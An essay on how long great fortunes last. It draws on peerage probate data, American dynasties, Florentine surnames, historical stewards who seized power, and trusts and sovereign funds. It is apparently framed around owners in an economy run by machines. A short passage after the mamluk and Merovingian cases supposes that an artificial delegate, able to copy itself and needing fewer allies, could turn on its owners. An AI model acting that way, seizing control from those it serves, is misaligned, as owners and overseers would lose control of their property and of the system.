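*Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) uses all the available probate grants for hereditary peers, the titled families at the top of the landed class. It finds that their average wealth did not fall during the agricultural depression, in absolute terms or relative to the rest of the country, and that serious decline began only with the Second World War. Historians had usually dated the decline of these families from the 1870s, when cheap imported food began to push down farm prices and rents.

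That average partly reflects new members. From the 1880s governments gave peerages to businessmen who were much richer than the old landed peers, and between the wars the newcomers' wealth masked a decline in the group as a whole. But the new fortunes later shrank faster than the old ones, until the difference disappeared. If landed habits or a dislike of commerce had caused the decline, the businessmen's heirs should have done better.

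The gentry, who owned land but had no peerage, also kept their personal wealth for longer than older accounts suggest. Rothery's *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870–1935* traced 250 landowners from 124 families in Devon, Hertfordshire and Lincolnshire. They left an average of about £78,000, with amounts ranging from £5 to £1.6 million. The averages stayed broadly level from decade to decade but rose among those who died between 1910 and 1919.

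Rothery attributes this to the families' move out of land. The Settled Land Acts of 1882 and 1890 allowed the current holder of a settled estate to sell it and choose how to reinvest the proceeds, which still belonged to the settlement. Landowners sold about 6 million acres between 1910 and 1921, mostly to their tenant farmers. Settlements had protected estates from extravagant heirs, but they had also kept families in land while it was losing value. The Acts let families move into other assets while keeping the capital out of the heirs' reach.

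The probate figures probably make the gentry's success look greater than it was. If a landowner removed an estate from its settlement and sold it, the money appeared in the records for the first time, although the family was no richer. The amounts are also not adjusted for inflation, and prices roughly doubled during the First World War. Still, Rothery's evidence shows that landowners could diversify when the law let them, which is hard to reconcile with Millidge's account of a class trapped in old capital.

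### When the owners lost the state

Landowners lost political power before they suffered their largest financial losses. Parliament extended the vote to more working men in 1867 and 1884, and in 1911 it took away the House of Lords' power to block a budget. Estate duty, a tax on property at death, started in 1894 with a top rate of 8%, which rose to 40% by 1920, 65% by 1941 and 80% after the Second World War. In 1938 Parliament voted to nationalise coal royalties, with compensation.

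A family pays a tax at death once every generation. If a generation lasts 30 years and the family pays in full, a duty of 8% costs as much as losing 0.3% of the fortune every year. A duty of 40% costs as much as losing 1.7% a year, and one of 80% as much as losing 5.2%. At 40%, the family's wealth halves every 41 years relative to that of an untaxed rival with the same investment returns, however high those returns are.

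These taxes fell on all large fortunes. Facundo Alvaredo, Anthony Atkinson and Salvatore Morelli estimate that the richest 1% of Britons owned about 70% of the country's wealth at the start of the twentieth century and less than 20% in the early 1980s. A 40% duty could have produced this fall of about 1.6% a year if everybody had paid, but many did not. Neil Cummins, an economic historian cited in *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018*, attributes between 20% and 32% of the recorded decline among the richest to wealth they hid in trusts and elsewhere. War, inflation and the spread of home ownership also reduced the top share, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects on the peerage from those of tax.

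Peers' fortunes began to recover in the 1980s, and by the end of the period they had returned to Victorian levels after inflation, though not relative to the rest of the economy. British output per person is now roughly seven times what it was in the 1870s, so a peer who leaves the same real sum as a Victorian ancestor leaves about a seventh as much relative to average income. That could satisfy an aristocrat who wanted only a comfortable rural life, but not one who wanted to run the country.

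Millidge is therefore right about where the landowners ended up, but his account of how they got there is less convincing, at least after 1858, when the peerage data begin. Peers kept pace through decades of industrial growth and a farming slump, then fell behind in a period of high taxes imposed by a state they no longer controlled. The data don't rule out a large loss of share before 1858.

Britain is also a favourable case. England and Scotland together had 322 peers in 1707, while eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps 3 or 4 million nobles, many of whom were never rich. Revolutionary governments in France and Russia seized noble estates. Historians can follow British fortunes through 150 years of continuous public records partly because no revolution interrupted the records. A study of British families will therefore tend to understate how often owners lose everything at once.

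### The missing billionaires

American fortunes provide another test, because their heirs could invest in one of the century's most successful stock markets. In *The Missing Billionaires* (2023), investment managers Victor Haghani and James White calculate that a family with $5 million in 1900 would now have about 16 billionaire heirs if it had invested in American shares and spent 2% of its wealth a year. The United States had around 4,000 millionaires in 1900. If a quarter of them had at least $5 million, their descendants should include about 16,000 billionaires. The country actually has fewer than 1,000, and hardly any inherited a fortune that goes back to 1900.

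The result depends on small annual differences in growth. To produce sixteen billionaires, one fortune of $5 million had to grow by almost 7% a year for about 120 years. If the family had lost one more percentage point a year, it would have $4.8 billion to share instead of $16 billion. If it had lost three more points a year, it would have around $400 million, too little for even one billionaire, without anybody having made a spectacular mistake.

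Haghani and White mostly blame families for taking the wrong amount of risk and spending more than their investments could support. But their benchmark is a harsh standard for the heirs, because nobody in 1900 knew that American shares would do so well, and cheap index funds did not exist for most of the century. A family that spread its money across the great powers of the day would have lost its Russian investments in 1917.

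Arnott, Bernstein and Wu reach a similar conclusion in *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* (2015), using the Forbes 400, an annual list of the richest Americans. They find that descendants typically halve their inherited wealth, relative to output per person, every 20 years or less. They were answering Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth tends to concentrate when the return on capital exceeds economic growth. They reply that this makes dynasties richer only if heirs don't dissipate the money through spending, gifts, taxes, bad investments and division among children.

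*Piketty's erroneous data*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, gives more of their results. Only 69 of the 400 people on the 1982 list were still represented in 2014, counting descendants. The wealth of those 69 had grown far more slowly than a passive portfolio of shares and bonds. Since these families stayed on the list, the others probably did worse on average.

A family can leave the list without becoming poor. The smallest fortune on it was about $75 million in 1982 and $1.55 billion in 2014, so a family that started at the bottom had to grow its wealth by almost 10% a year just to stay. Even a family that earned that return could fall off the list by dividing the money between two children. Zheng (2021) points out that list-based data omit the formerly wealthy, and builds a panel that follows households after they drop off.

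Arnott and colleagues' figure doesn't show how much each of their five causes contributed to the decline. A fortune that halves every 20 years loses 3.4% a year. If each heir has two children and divides the fortune equally between them every 30 years, each branch loses 2.3% a year relative to an undivided fortune. A 40% estate tax in each generation adds 1.7% a year. Division and tax could therefore account for the entire decline, even if the heirs were frugal and their managers faultless. American families often avoid much of the tax, which leaves more of the decline to be explained by spending, gifts and poor investment.

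Unlike the other losses, dividing a fortune among ten cousins doesn't reduce the family's share of national wealth, as long as they invest it as well as before. But the family can no longer act as one owner unless the cousins keep the money under common management. English aristocrats avoided division by leaving most of the estate to the eldest son, which preserved the fortune but left the other children with much less.

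None of these figures separate losses caused by disloyal managers from other losses. Fees, theft and honest bad investments all show up as slower growth, and nobody outside the family sees the accounts. The poor results of American heirs could equally be due to large agency costs or to small ones combined with heavy spending by the heirs.

More recent evidence suggests that the largest fortunes have become more durable. Gomez, an economist who studies top wealth shares, found that fewer than 10% of the households on the 1983 Forbes 400 were still there in 2017, but that single figure can't show whether turnover slowed over the period. Fernholz and Hagler (2024), in *Rising Inequality and Declining Mobility in the Forbes 400*, measured how turnover changed between 1985 and 2020. They linked relatives across generations, so when Steve Jobs died and his widow joined the list, they counted the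 two as one continuing dynasty.

Fernholz and Hagler compared each family's rank with its rank five years later. Among the top 200 families, the correlation rose from about 0.55 in the late 1980s to more than 0.7 after 2010. Over the whole period, the number of new families entering the top 50 and top 100 fell sharply, and the top 50's share of the wealth in the data rose from about 35% to almost 55%. Higher returns for the richest families could explain this. Fernholz and Hagler also mention possible explanations that would make the trend less reliable, including more deaths among the early members and unreliable lists in the early years. Even if the trend is real, 35 years is little more than one generation, and many of the founders were alive for most of it.

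### Six centuries in Florence

A few advantages survive for much longer. *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run* (Barone and Mocetti, 2021) compares Florence's residents in 1427 with those in 2011. A detailed tax survey the city carried out in 1427 covered about 10,000 families. No genealogy connects these families to modern taxpayers, so Barone and Mocetti used surnames. They estimated the typical earnings and wealth for each surname in 1427 and tested whether these predicted the averages for people with that surname in 2011. The comparison covers about 800 surnames and 52,000 modern taxpayers.

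The old differences are still detectable. People whose surname was at the 90th percentile of wealth in 1427 now have about 12% more property wealth and earn about 5% more than those whose surname was at the 10th. To test whether this was chance, Barone and Mocetti shuffled the modern surnames at random a million times, and fewer than 1% of the shuffles produced a link as strong as the real one. Descendants of the upper third were also less likely to end up in the bottom third.

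These numbers are discouraging, however, for an owner who wants to keep a share of wealth. The estimated wealth elasticity is between 0.02 and 0.03, which means that if one family was ten times as rich as another in 1427, its descendants are only 5% to 7% richer than the other's. Losing almost all of the advantage didn't require much mobility in any one generation. The same loss would result if each of about 20 generations kept roughly 83% of the advantage it inherited, which would halve the advantage about every 110 years.

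Barone and Mocetti think mobility was lower in the fifteenth century than it is now, so the real decline was probably slower at first. Some modern Florentines with old Florentine surnames descend from immigrants who happened to have the same name, which would make persistence look weaker than it was. The comparison also omits families that left the city or died out, and privacy rules excluded surnames with five or fewer taxpayers. Barone and Mocetti tested for several of these problems and found similar results.

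The study doesn't show why the advantage faded. Capital may not have been its most durable part, since some families remained overrepresented in well-paid professions that already existed in 1427, such as law and banking. An heir who loses a fortune can still benefit from education, connections and a respected name, but these would be worth much less to satisfied owners if machines did all the professional work.

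### Agents who gained at their owners' expense

Three older cases show what a delegate can do with control over something the owner cannot inspect. In the mildest, many large landowners in eighteenth-century Ireland lived in England or Dublin and did not want to manage hundreds of small tenants. They leased big blocks of land to middlemen, often for 31 years or the lifetimes of three named people. The middlemen divided the land and sublet it at whatever rents they could get.

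The middleman controlled the tenants, the rents and most of the information about what the land could earn. The landowner received a fixed sum and had little way of checking what the tenants paid. Even an owner who found out couldn't raise the rent until the lease ended. As food prices rose in the second half of the century, the middlemen kept most of the increase. If an estate worth £1,000 a year was let on a 31-year lease and its market rent rose by 2% a year, the middleman would keep almost £850 of the £1,850 a year that tenants paid by the end.

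The landowners never lost their title. As the old leases expired, many stopped using middlemen and let directly to the farmers. They then received the higher rent, but they didn't recover the income they had already missed. The English agricultural writer Arthur Young, who toured Ireland in the 1770s, condemned middlemen as oppressive parasites. Later historians have been kinder to some middlemen, who improved land and took on risks that absentee owners didn't want. The fixed rent also protected owners when prices fell. The Grosvenors' building leases in London were much longer, typically up to 99 years, yet the family did well, partly because they got the land back with a house on it when each lease expired.

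The Merovingian kings of the Franks, who ruled most of what is now France and western Germany, lost much more. Their mayors of the palace began as managers of the royal household but came to control access to the king, grants of royal land, appointments and eventually the army. Several kings inherited as children, which gave the mayors years to build their own following. A king could no longer tell whether the nobles who obeyed orders in his name were loyal to him or to the mayor who had rewarded them.

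The mayors took a long time to replace the kings. In the 650s a mayor named Grimoald put his own son on the throne of the eastern kingdom, but rival nobles soon brought him down. His relatives were more careful. After winning effective control of the whole kingdom in battle in 687, they continued to rule through Merovingian kings. Charles Martel left the throne empty from 737 until his death in 741 but didn't take the title. His son Pippin finally took it in 751, after asking the pope whether a man without power should be called king, and the last Merovingian king went to a monastery.

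The best-known description of the powerless kings, travelling by ox cart and living off a single estate, comes from Einhard, a courtier of Pippin's son Charlemagne. Einhard had every reason to make the old dynasty look useless. Even so, the sequence of events shows that legal title can outlast control by more than 60 years, and that an observer who checked only who was king would have missed the loss of control during that time.

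In Egypt, the delegates were slaves bought by al-Salih Ayyub, who became sultan in 1240. He distrusted many of his free soldiers and his relatives, so he bought large numbers of young Turkish slaves from the steppes and trained them as elite cavalry called mamluks. They owed him their training, rank and income, and they appear to have served him well. He died in 1249 while a French crusading army was invading, and his mamluks played a leading part in defeating it.

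His son Turanshah arrived to take over and began giving posts to his own followers. The mamluks killed him in 1250. They controlled the most effective force in the country and had been loyal to the man who bought them. Turanshah could not have checked beforehand whether they would be loyal to him too, and he had no comparable force to protect him if they weren't. Mamluk sultans then ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517, and their heirs had the same problem. Baybars became sultan in 1260 and left the throne to a son, but another mamluk commander, Qalawun, took it from the family within three years of Baybars's death.

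Al-Salih's arrangement worked for him but failed at the first inheritance. An owner whose delegate is devoted to one person's wishes could face the same danger, because the delegate may have no reason to obey that person's heirs.

### A loyal steward, and why he stayed loyal

James Loch, a Scottish lawyer, had enormous power over the estates of the Leveson-Gower family, later Dukes of Sutherland, whom he served from 1812 until his death in 1855. The head of the family, the Marquess of Stafford, received a large income from the Bridgewater Canal, which carried goods between Liverpool and Manchester. In the 1820s merchants proposed a railway between the same cities. Loch helped negotiate a deal in which the marquess bought about a fifth of the railway's shares for £100,000. Because it had a capable agent, the family acquired a large stake in the railway that threatened its canal income.

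Loch had little to gain from betraying his employers. They could read his accounts and dismiss him, and he had no soldiers. If he had claimed the estates for himself, a court would have ruled against him and the government would have enforced the ruling. Other aristocrats also employed him as an adviser, so he benefited greatly from a reputation for honesty. The mayors and the mamluks worked for owners who depended on them for enforcement, whereas Loch's employers could rely on the state, which landowners still largely controlled.

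Loch's loyalty to the owners did not help the tenants. He oversaw the removal of thousands of people from the Sutherland estate in the Scottish Highlands to make room for sheep. He served the owners' interests as he understood them, and his position did not require him to serve anyone else's.

These four cases cannot show how often delegates turn on their owners, because chroniclers wrote about stewards who seized kingdoms and said little about the many who collected rents honestly and retired. Nobody has a full list of powerful delegates from which to calculate an annual risk of betrayal. The cases are better evidence of what made betrayal possible: the delegate controlled force or information, the owner or heir was too weak to supervise, and no outside authority could restore the property.

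The agents were also human, which affected what they wanted and what they could do. Pippin's family wanted a throne for its descendants. An artificial delegate might not share that ambition, or might have aims no medieval steward had. Grimoald failed because other nobles turned against him, and even a mamluk commander needed comrades who would fight. A delegate that could copy itself would need fewer willing allies. Owners' choices mattered as well. The Grosvenors could have sold their London fields, and Turanshah could have shared posts with his father's soldiers, but there is no way to observe what would have happened if they had.

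### Citizens who live on rents

The citizens of the Persian Gulf oil states come closer than any landed class to being a whole population of owners. They make up about a tenth of the people in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and roughly a third in Kuwait. Foreigners do most private-sector work. Citizens receive a share of the oil income through government jobs, subsidies, housing and free services, and most pay no income tax.

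Citizens of the Gulf oil states have kept their privileged position over the foreign workforce for more than half a century. Migrant workers can't vote, rarely become citizens and usually need an employer's sponsorship to stay. They come from many countries, and the government can deport anyone who organises a protest. Doing nearly all the labour has given migrants very little power. This is evidence against the idea that a population must lose its wealth once it stops working, though oil is unusually easy to keep because it is in a fixed place and a country needs only a few companies to extract and sell it.

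Citizens have much less control over the ruling families who manage the oil on their behalf. Saudi Arabia has no elected national legislature. The United Arab Emirates has an advisory council, and an electorate selected by the rulers chooses half its members. Qatar elected most of a legislative council for the first time in 2021 and abolished those elections after a referendum in 2024. Kuwait long had the strongest parliament in the region, but in May 2024 the emir suspended it for up to four years. The Kuwaiti government has since revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, who lost their claim to many of the benefits as a result.

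Political scientists disagree about how far the oil money itself explains this. The usual argument is that oil income frees a government from needing taxes, and so from bargaining with taxpayers, and lets it buy support or pay for repression. Michael Ross examined 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that greater dependence on oil exports went with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries for much longer, in some cases from 1800, and found no general tendency for rising resource income to make them more authoritarian. The Gulf monarchies were not democracies before oil, so their present governments are not evidence that rents destroyed democracy there. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and remained one.

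*The Wages of Oil* (2014), Michael Herb's comparison of Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, bears most directly on satisfied owners. Dubai's rulers built ports, airlines and property businesses and brought in enormous numbers of foreign workers, while Kuwait diversified much less. Herb argues that most Kuwaitis worked for the state and gained little from private business, so the parliament they elected had little reason to support business growth. On this account, citizens who already had enough used their influence to protect their salaries and benefits. The Emirati rulers owned many of the businesses and, without such a parliament, could pursue growth while answering to almost nobody.

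Kuwait's history also shows how much a small population of owners may depend on outsiders. Iraq invaded in August 1990 and occupied the country within about two days. The ruling family fled, and Kuwait recovered its territory and oil only because an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out in early 1991.

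## How trusts, endowments and public funds have fared

Founders have long used trusts to stop heirs from spending, dividing or neglecting what they inherit. Trustees must follow the founder's written terms, so a founder can require them to reinvest for a century, and the heirs can't overrule it. Endowments do something similar for universities, and public funds for whole populations. If the right instructions were enough to preserve an owner's share of wealth, some of these funds should be enormous by now.

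### Franklin's gifts to Boston and Philadelphia

When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money to young married tradesmen at 5% interest and add the interest to the fund. He expected each fund to reach £131,000 after a hundred years, according to *The Last Page*, an article on the gifts. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another century. After the second century, each fund would hold £4,061,000, about $18 million at the exchange rate of Franklin's day, which the city would share with the state.

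Benjamin Franklin's fund for Boston held about $4.5 million in 1990, as Woltman (1990) reported in *Benjamin Franklin’s ‘Penny Saved’ Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities*. His fund for Philadelphia held about $2 million, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?* Boston therefore ended with a quarter of the planned sum and Philadelphia with a ninth.

Most of Philadelphia's shortfall arose early. By 1907 its fund had grown by only about 3.2% a year, to $172,350, less than a third of what Franklin had expected well before then. The city gave $133,076 of this to the Franklin Institute, a science museum. The remaining $39,000 or so then grew by about 4.8% a year, close to Franklin's 5%, but it had started too small and too late to make up the shortfall. Philanthropy Roundtable partly blames the decline of apprenticeship, which Franklin had assumed would go on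 supplying borrowers. Philadelphia kept lending to individuals anyway, as he had wanted. Boston followed his wishes less closely, putting more emphasis on safe investments, and ended up with over twice as much.

BenefitsPRO's *The Tale of Two Trusts* (2017) blames political control for the slow growth of Boston's fund, which grew by 75% in the 1950s. It compares the fund with the private Schoellkopf Fund, which had few restrictions on its investments and grew by 285%. But American shares returned nearly 500% in that decade, including dividends, so any fund that held mostly loans and bonds would have fallen far behind, whether or not politicians controlled it.

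Even if everything had gone well, Franklin's plan would not have kept pace with the American economy. Economic historians put national income at roughly $190 million in 1790, and by 1990 it was almost $6 trillion. It therefore grew about 5.3% a year before adjusting for inflation, slightly faster than Franklin's 5%. A fund that earned 5% for two centuries and paid out nothing would still have shrunk by almost half relative to the economy.

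### Thellusson's will

Peter Thellusson, a London financier who died in 1797, worried his contemporaries much more. He left about £600,000 to trustees and told them to reinvest the income for as long as any of nine male descendants lived. After that the money would go to his oldest male descendant. His sons would get none of it. The family challenged the will in court, but the House of Lords upheld it in 1805. Sitkoff (2005), in *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income*, cites a well-known forecast that the fund would reach between £19 million and £38.4 million.

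The trust ended in 1856 with less than £1 million. Part of the gap arose because the £19 million forecast was too high. At 5% a year, £600,000 takes about 71 years to reach that sum, and the trust lasted only 59. At that rate it would still have reached over £10 million, but it grew by less than 0.9% a year.

Legal and management costs explain some of the shortfall, but not most of it. By 1833 the estate had paid £178,827 in such costs, according to a parliamentary bill described in Hansard, the record of debates. That is about £5,000 a year, or 0.8% of the original fortune. A fund that earned 5% a year and lost 0.8% to costs would still have reached nearly £7 million.

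The will also required the trustees to buy land. Land was expensive during the wars with France, and farm prices fell after 1815. According to another MP, the trustees chose estates to suit the family's convenience, which is unlikely to have produced the best return. Sitkoff adds that trust law long encouraged trustees to put too much into mortgages and bonds.

Parliament passed the Accumulations Act of 1800 before anyone could know whether the forecast would come true. The Act came too late to affect Thellusson's will but stopped anyone from copying it. Under the Act, a founder could order trustees to accumulate income only during the founder's own life, for 21 years after the founder's death, or while certain heirs were still children.

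In 1833 Parliament intervened in the Thellusson trust itself with a bill to get the estate out of Chancery. Sir Robert Inglis objected that Parliament should not alter a valid will after 36 years. Daniel O'Connell answered that the bill would carry out Thellusson's wishes better than the court had. Sir Robert Peel called the will almost insane and voted for the bill.

### Holdeen's thousand years

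Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, was inspired by Franklin but thought Franklin's term of two hundred years was too short. He made about 186 agreements to create trusts, according to the United States Tax Court's *Estate of Holdeen v. Commissioner* (1975). The trusts before the court were to last 500 or 1,000 years and then pay everything to Pennsylvania, so that the state could abolish taxes.

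One man put in $2.8 million and expected it to grow to quadrillions, according to Mises Wire's *The Future of Freedom Fund and the “Unimaginable Power”*, which draws on a 1996 newspaper report. Sums this large don't require high returns. At 4% a year, $2.8 million becomes over $900 trillion in 500 years.

Holdeen's terms would have slowed this growth considerably. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Trust of Holdeen* (1979) quotes the deed of a trust that was to run from 1945 to 2444. It paid the Unitarian Universalist Association, a liberal church body, one five-hundredth of its income after the first year, two five-hundredths after the second, and so on. Over the whole period it would have reinvested only about half of its income, so it would have grown about as much as a fund that reinvests everything for 250 years. At 5% a year, a dollar in such a trust would become about $200,000, compared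 with $39 billion in a fund that pays out nothing for 500 years.

The courts ended the scheme long before any of this could happen. The tax authorities challenged the trusts first and lost. After Holdeen's death in 1967, the church body sued for all the income, arguing that the trusts would eventually absorb the world's money and give his descendants unimaginable power. A Philadelphia judge agreed in 1977 that accumulating income for centuries was unreasonable, and the state's supreme court confirmed that the instruction had been void from the start. The trusts still exist, and they grew to more than $20 million. The Unitarian Universalist Association's *Financials & Support*, part of its 2025 annual report, lists a contribution of $1,796,000 from the trusts to the church's budget.

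The trusts had kept growing for three decades, and poor investment played no part in the outcome. Holdeen had named a living beneficiary to make the trusts legal, and that beneficiary preferred to receive the money right away.

He probably would not have owned the world otherwise. Marginal Revolution's *The magic of compound interest* (2011) discusses another of his trusts, which is meant to go to a small New York college in 2936. It points out that the fund could be huge in dollars but still small or middling relative to the economy, because returns may not exceed economic growth in the long run.

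A trust that earns the average return and reinvests all of it increases its share of wealth if other owners spend part of their returns. Sitkoff therefore goes too far in saying that an accumulating trust can gain a disproportionate share of wealth only if it outperforms all other investments. The three trusts failed because they earned less than the average return, paid high costs or had to stop reinvesting.

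### The limits on accumulation, and how they loosened

Two old rules restrict private trusts. The rule against perpetuities requires the ownership of each interest in the property to become certain within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the trust began. If the founder names a baby granddaughter as that person and she lives to 90, the trust can last about 110 years. The rule against accumulations limits how long trustees can reinvest income, usually to the same period.

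Lawyers defend these rules partly on the grounds that no one can foresee much. Arthur Hobhouse, a Victorian critic of the "dead hand", wrote that beyond the people a founder knows, "the wisest judgment is constantly baffled by the course of events". A nineteenth-century Pennsylvania judge worried instead that a trust like Thellusson's might come to own all the property in the state.

The Michigan lumber millionaire Wellington Burt used almost the full period. He died in 1919 and made most of his family wait until 21 years after the death of his last surviving grandchild. Twelve descendants shared about $100 million in 2011. In the comments on The Faculty Lounge's *Remote Descendants and the Real Beneficiaries of Long-Term Trusts* (2011), one reader was sure the trustees had stolen much of the family's money. Another thought much of it had probably been in the family's lumber business, which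 could have collapsed without any dishonesty. After 92 years, the descendants could not easily find out which reader was right.

Charitable trusts are exempt from both rules, but courts can strike down an accumulation they find unreasonable, as one did in Holdeen's case. American private foundations must pay out at least 5% of their assets each year. Trammell and Patel say that foundations can largely avoid this requirement, and that it will matter little at the high interest rates they expect. They are right about absolute size, since a foundation that earns 40% and pays out 5% still grows very fast. But the payout works like a 5% yearly fee, so the foundation's wealth halves every 14 years relative to that of an equally good investor who pays out nothing.

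The limits on private trusts have become much weaker, especially in the United States. Wisconsin, South Dakota and Idaho allowed perpetual trusts before 1986, but few founders wanted them. That year Congress introduced a tax on wealth that skips a generation, with an exemption for a limited sum. A trust that used the exemption could pass wealth down the generations without paying the tax, for as long as state law let the trust last. The law professor Lawrence Waggoner argues in *From Here to Eternity* (2011) that the exemption created an artificial demand for perpetual trusts. The exemption began at $1 million and has been $15 million per person since January 2026.

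States then competed for the business. By 2005, twenty had abolished the rule against perpetuities for trusts. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2005) estimated that about $100 billion had moved to these states by 2003, though they couldn't tell how much of it was in perpetual trusts. Florida now allows trusts to last 1,000 years. England set a fixed limit of 125 years in 2009 and dropped the limit on accumulation for most new private trusts.

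Sitkoff noticed that some American states had abolished the rule against perpetuities but overlooked the rule against accumulations. A trust there might be allowed to last forever without being allowed to keep reinvesting its income for that long. A family that wants a trust to accumulate for centuries therefore needs to check both rules.

Most of the demand for dynasty trusts followed a tax exemption, so their popularity doesn't show that many families want to accumulate without limit. According to Jotwell, a journal in which law professors review each other's work, state legislatures wanted the trust business, and lawyers and trust companies wanted clients that would last for generations. Waggoner doubts that dynasty trusts serve the families who set them up. If every descendant has two children, a founder has over a thousand descendants in the tenth generation alone, and their shares may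 be too small to give anyone a reason to watch the trustee closely.

### What funds earn and what they cost

Large funds have some advantages over small ones. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, Thomas Piketty gives returns for American university endowments between 1980 and 2010, after inflation and management costs. Endowments under $100 million earned 6.2% a year, those above $1 billion earned 8.8%, and Harvard, Yale and Princeton earned 10.2%. If a fund earning 6.2% and a fund earning 10.2% spend at the same rate, the first fund's wealth relative to the second halves in about 19 years. Harvard was paying nearly $100 million a year for management, only about 0.3% of its endowment. A college with a $100 million endowment couldn't have paid for such a team.

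Size has helped less in some recent years. In the year to June 2024, endowments above $5 billion earned 9.1% and those below $50 million earned 13%, according to the annual survey by the university finance officers' association NACUBO and the investment firm Commonfund. The small ones held more listed shares, which had done very well, while the large ones held more private investments. A year or two of such results doesn't disprove Piketty's thirty-year pattern, but it suggests that the pattern depends on what the large funds own.

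Most investors would do better to stop paying for skill. In *The Cost of Active Investing* (2008), the economist Kenneth French added up what investors in American shares paid in fees and trading costs between 1980 and 2006 and subtracted what they would have paid to hold the whole market. The difference was 0.67% of the market's value a year. Investors as a group own the market and can't beat it, so the money bought them only more accurate prices. Costs have fallen since. In 2024, actively managed American share funds charged 0.64% a year on average, weighted by size, and share index funds charged 0.05%, according to the Investment Company Institute, the industry's trade body.

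Small trusts still pay much higher fees. Richard Wells, who died in 1968, left a trust that supports cadets at the Virginia Military Institute. Its bank charged roughly $18,500 a year between 2010 and 2020, while the trust grew from $1.5 million to $2.1 million, according to LexBlog's *In re Tr. B Under Agreement of Richard H. Wells*. Those fees were about 1% of the assets, and McAndrews Law (2024) reports that they took 28% of the income. The institute's foundation asked to end the trust and manage the money itself, which it said would save about $13,450 a year, but the Pennsylvania courts refused. An owner can sometimes win a narrower argument about fees. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Pa. Court Tells Bank It Cannot Raise Fees Charged to Multimillion-Dollar Trust* (2005) describes a ruling that stopped a bank from raising its fees on a $132 million charitable trust.

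### Norway and Alaska

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, which invests the state's oil income abroad, has come closer than any of these private trusts to what a satisfied owner would want. It held about 21 trillion kroner, or roughly $2 trillion, at the end of 2025. Norwegians make up less than 0.1% of the world's people, but their fund owns about 1.5% of the shares of the world's listed companies. It costs around 0.04% a year to run, because it mostly follows the market and spreads its expenses over such a large sum.

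Under a 2001 guideline, Norway's government aims to spend only its oil fund's expected return after inflation. Politicians first estimated that return at 4% a year, then lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. The fund has earned a little over 4% a year after inflation and costs since 1998, and recent budgets have spent slightly less than 3% of it. The constitution does not require this restraint, and spending rose above 3% in 2020, during the pandemic. New oil money has also contributed a great deal to the fund's growing share of world markets. Once that money stops, the fund will keep its share only if other shareholders spend about the same fraction of their wealth as Norway does.

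The Alaska Permanent Fund, which voters created in 1976, held about $85 billion in mid-2025. The state constitution protects the principal, but legislators can spend the accumulated earnings by a simple majority. A 2018 rule now allows an annual draw of 5% of the fund's average value over five earlier years. Part of the money goes to residents as an annual dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025.

The dividend gave Alaskans a reason to guard the fund. When the state asked voters in 1999 whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to pay for government, 83% said no. But in 2016 the governor, facing a budget crisis after oil prices collapsed, vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. The fund survived, but the state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that residents, its intended beneficiaries, had no automatic right to the dividend.

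The next table shows how long each of these drains takes to halve a fund's wealth relative to a fund that earns the same return and pays nothing. It treats each drain as a fixed percentage of the fund.

| Cost or payout | Yearly rate | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|
| American foundations' minimum payout | 5% | 14 |
| Alaska's draw | 5% | 14 |
| Norway's spending guideline | 3% | 23 |
| Trustee's fee, Wells trust | 1% | 69 |
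| Thellusson's legal and management costs | 0.8% | 84 |
| Extra cost of active investing, 1980–2006 | 0.67% | 103 |
| American share index funds, 2024 | 0.05% | 1,400 |
| Norway's management costs | 0.04% | 1,700 |

Delegation has become very cheap in the best-run funds. Norway's own spending reduces its relative wealth about 75 times as much as the cost of managers does. The fund exists to be spent on the country's wants, but a country with limited wants could let the percentage it spends fall as the fund grows. Neither Norway's guideline nor Alaska's does this automatically, because both link spending to the size of the fund.

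### When a fund outgrows its purpose

Beryl Buck, a widow in Marin County, north of San Francisco, died in 1975. She left oil company shares worth around $10 million to the San Francisco Foundation, with instructions to spend the money on the needy and on other charitable purposes in Marin, which was one of the richest counties in the United States. A few years later Shell bought the company, and the shares turned into about $260 million.

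In 1984 the foundation asked a court to let it spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby. It argued that Buck couldn't have foreseen such a fortune and would have wanted it to do more good. Marin's officials replied that she had named the county and meant it. American law lets a court redirect a charitable gift if the original purpose has become impossible or impractical, but Marin still had people to help and parks to maintain.

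The foundation gave up after a long trial, and the money stayed in Marin. Under the settlement, the foundation handed the trust to a new body based there and received more than $6 million for legal fees and transition costs, as the Los Angeles Times' *Settlement Reached in Legal Battle Over $420-Million Charitable Trust* reported in 1986.

The foundation's case quite closely resembles that of satisfied owners, although nobody stole anything and the foundation had better motives than most agents who depart from instructions. Marin County's more urgent needs didn't grow with the oil money, and the people managing the surplus thought they had a better use for it. Buck's wishes survived because Marin had officials with the standing and the money to defend them. Someone who leaves a fortune to a purpose without such defenders would be in a weaker position.

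Some people think trustees should adapt. One reader of the blog Outside the Beltway argued that any long-lived trust implicitly requires its trustees to change its mission to keep it respected. Cecil Rhodes restricted his Oxford scholarships to men. Women became eligible only in the 1970s, and few people now would want the original rule back. The banker Stephen Girard's will of 1830 founded a Philadelphia school for poor white orphan boys, which admitted black pupils only in 1968, after years of litigation. When Girard's trustees later asked to drop the boarding and high school programmes because money was short, a court refused, according to Nonprofit Issues.

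A trustee who is free to correct a founder's prejudices can also replace the founder's aims, and it is often hard to tell beforehand which a change will do.

### Binding heirs more tightly

Trammell and Patel expect advanced AI to strengthen what they call "commitment technology", the ways people can bind themselves or their heirs. It may be much easier to get an AI system to commit to a policy than to get a person to do so. They compare today's trusts with the fee tail, an old form of ownership that kept land in a fixed line of heirs and stopped any of them from selling it. Most Western countries abolished the fee tail one or two centuries ago. Trammell and Patel think that such devices will spread again and that a growing share of income will go to families and foundations that use them to spend slowly.

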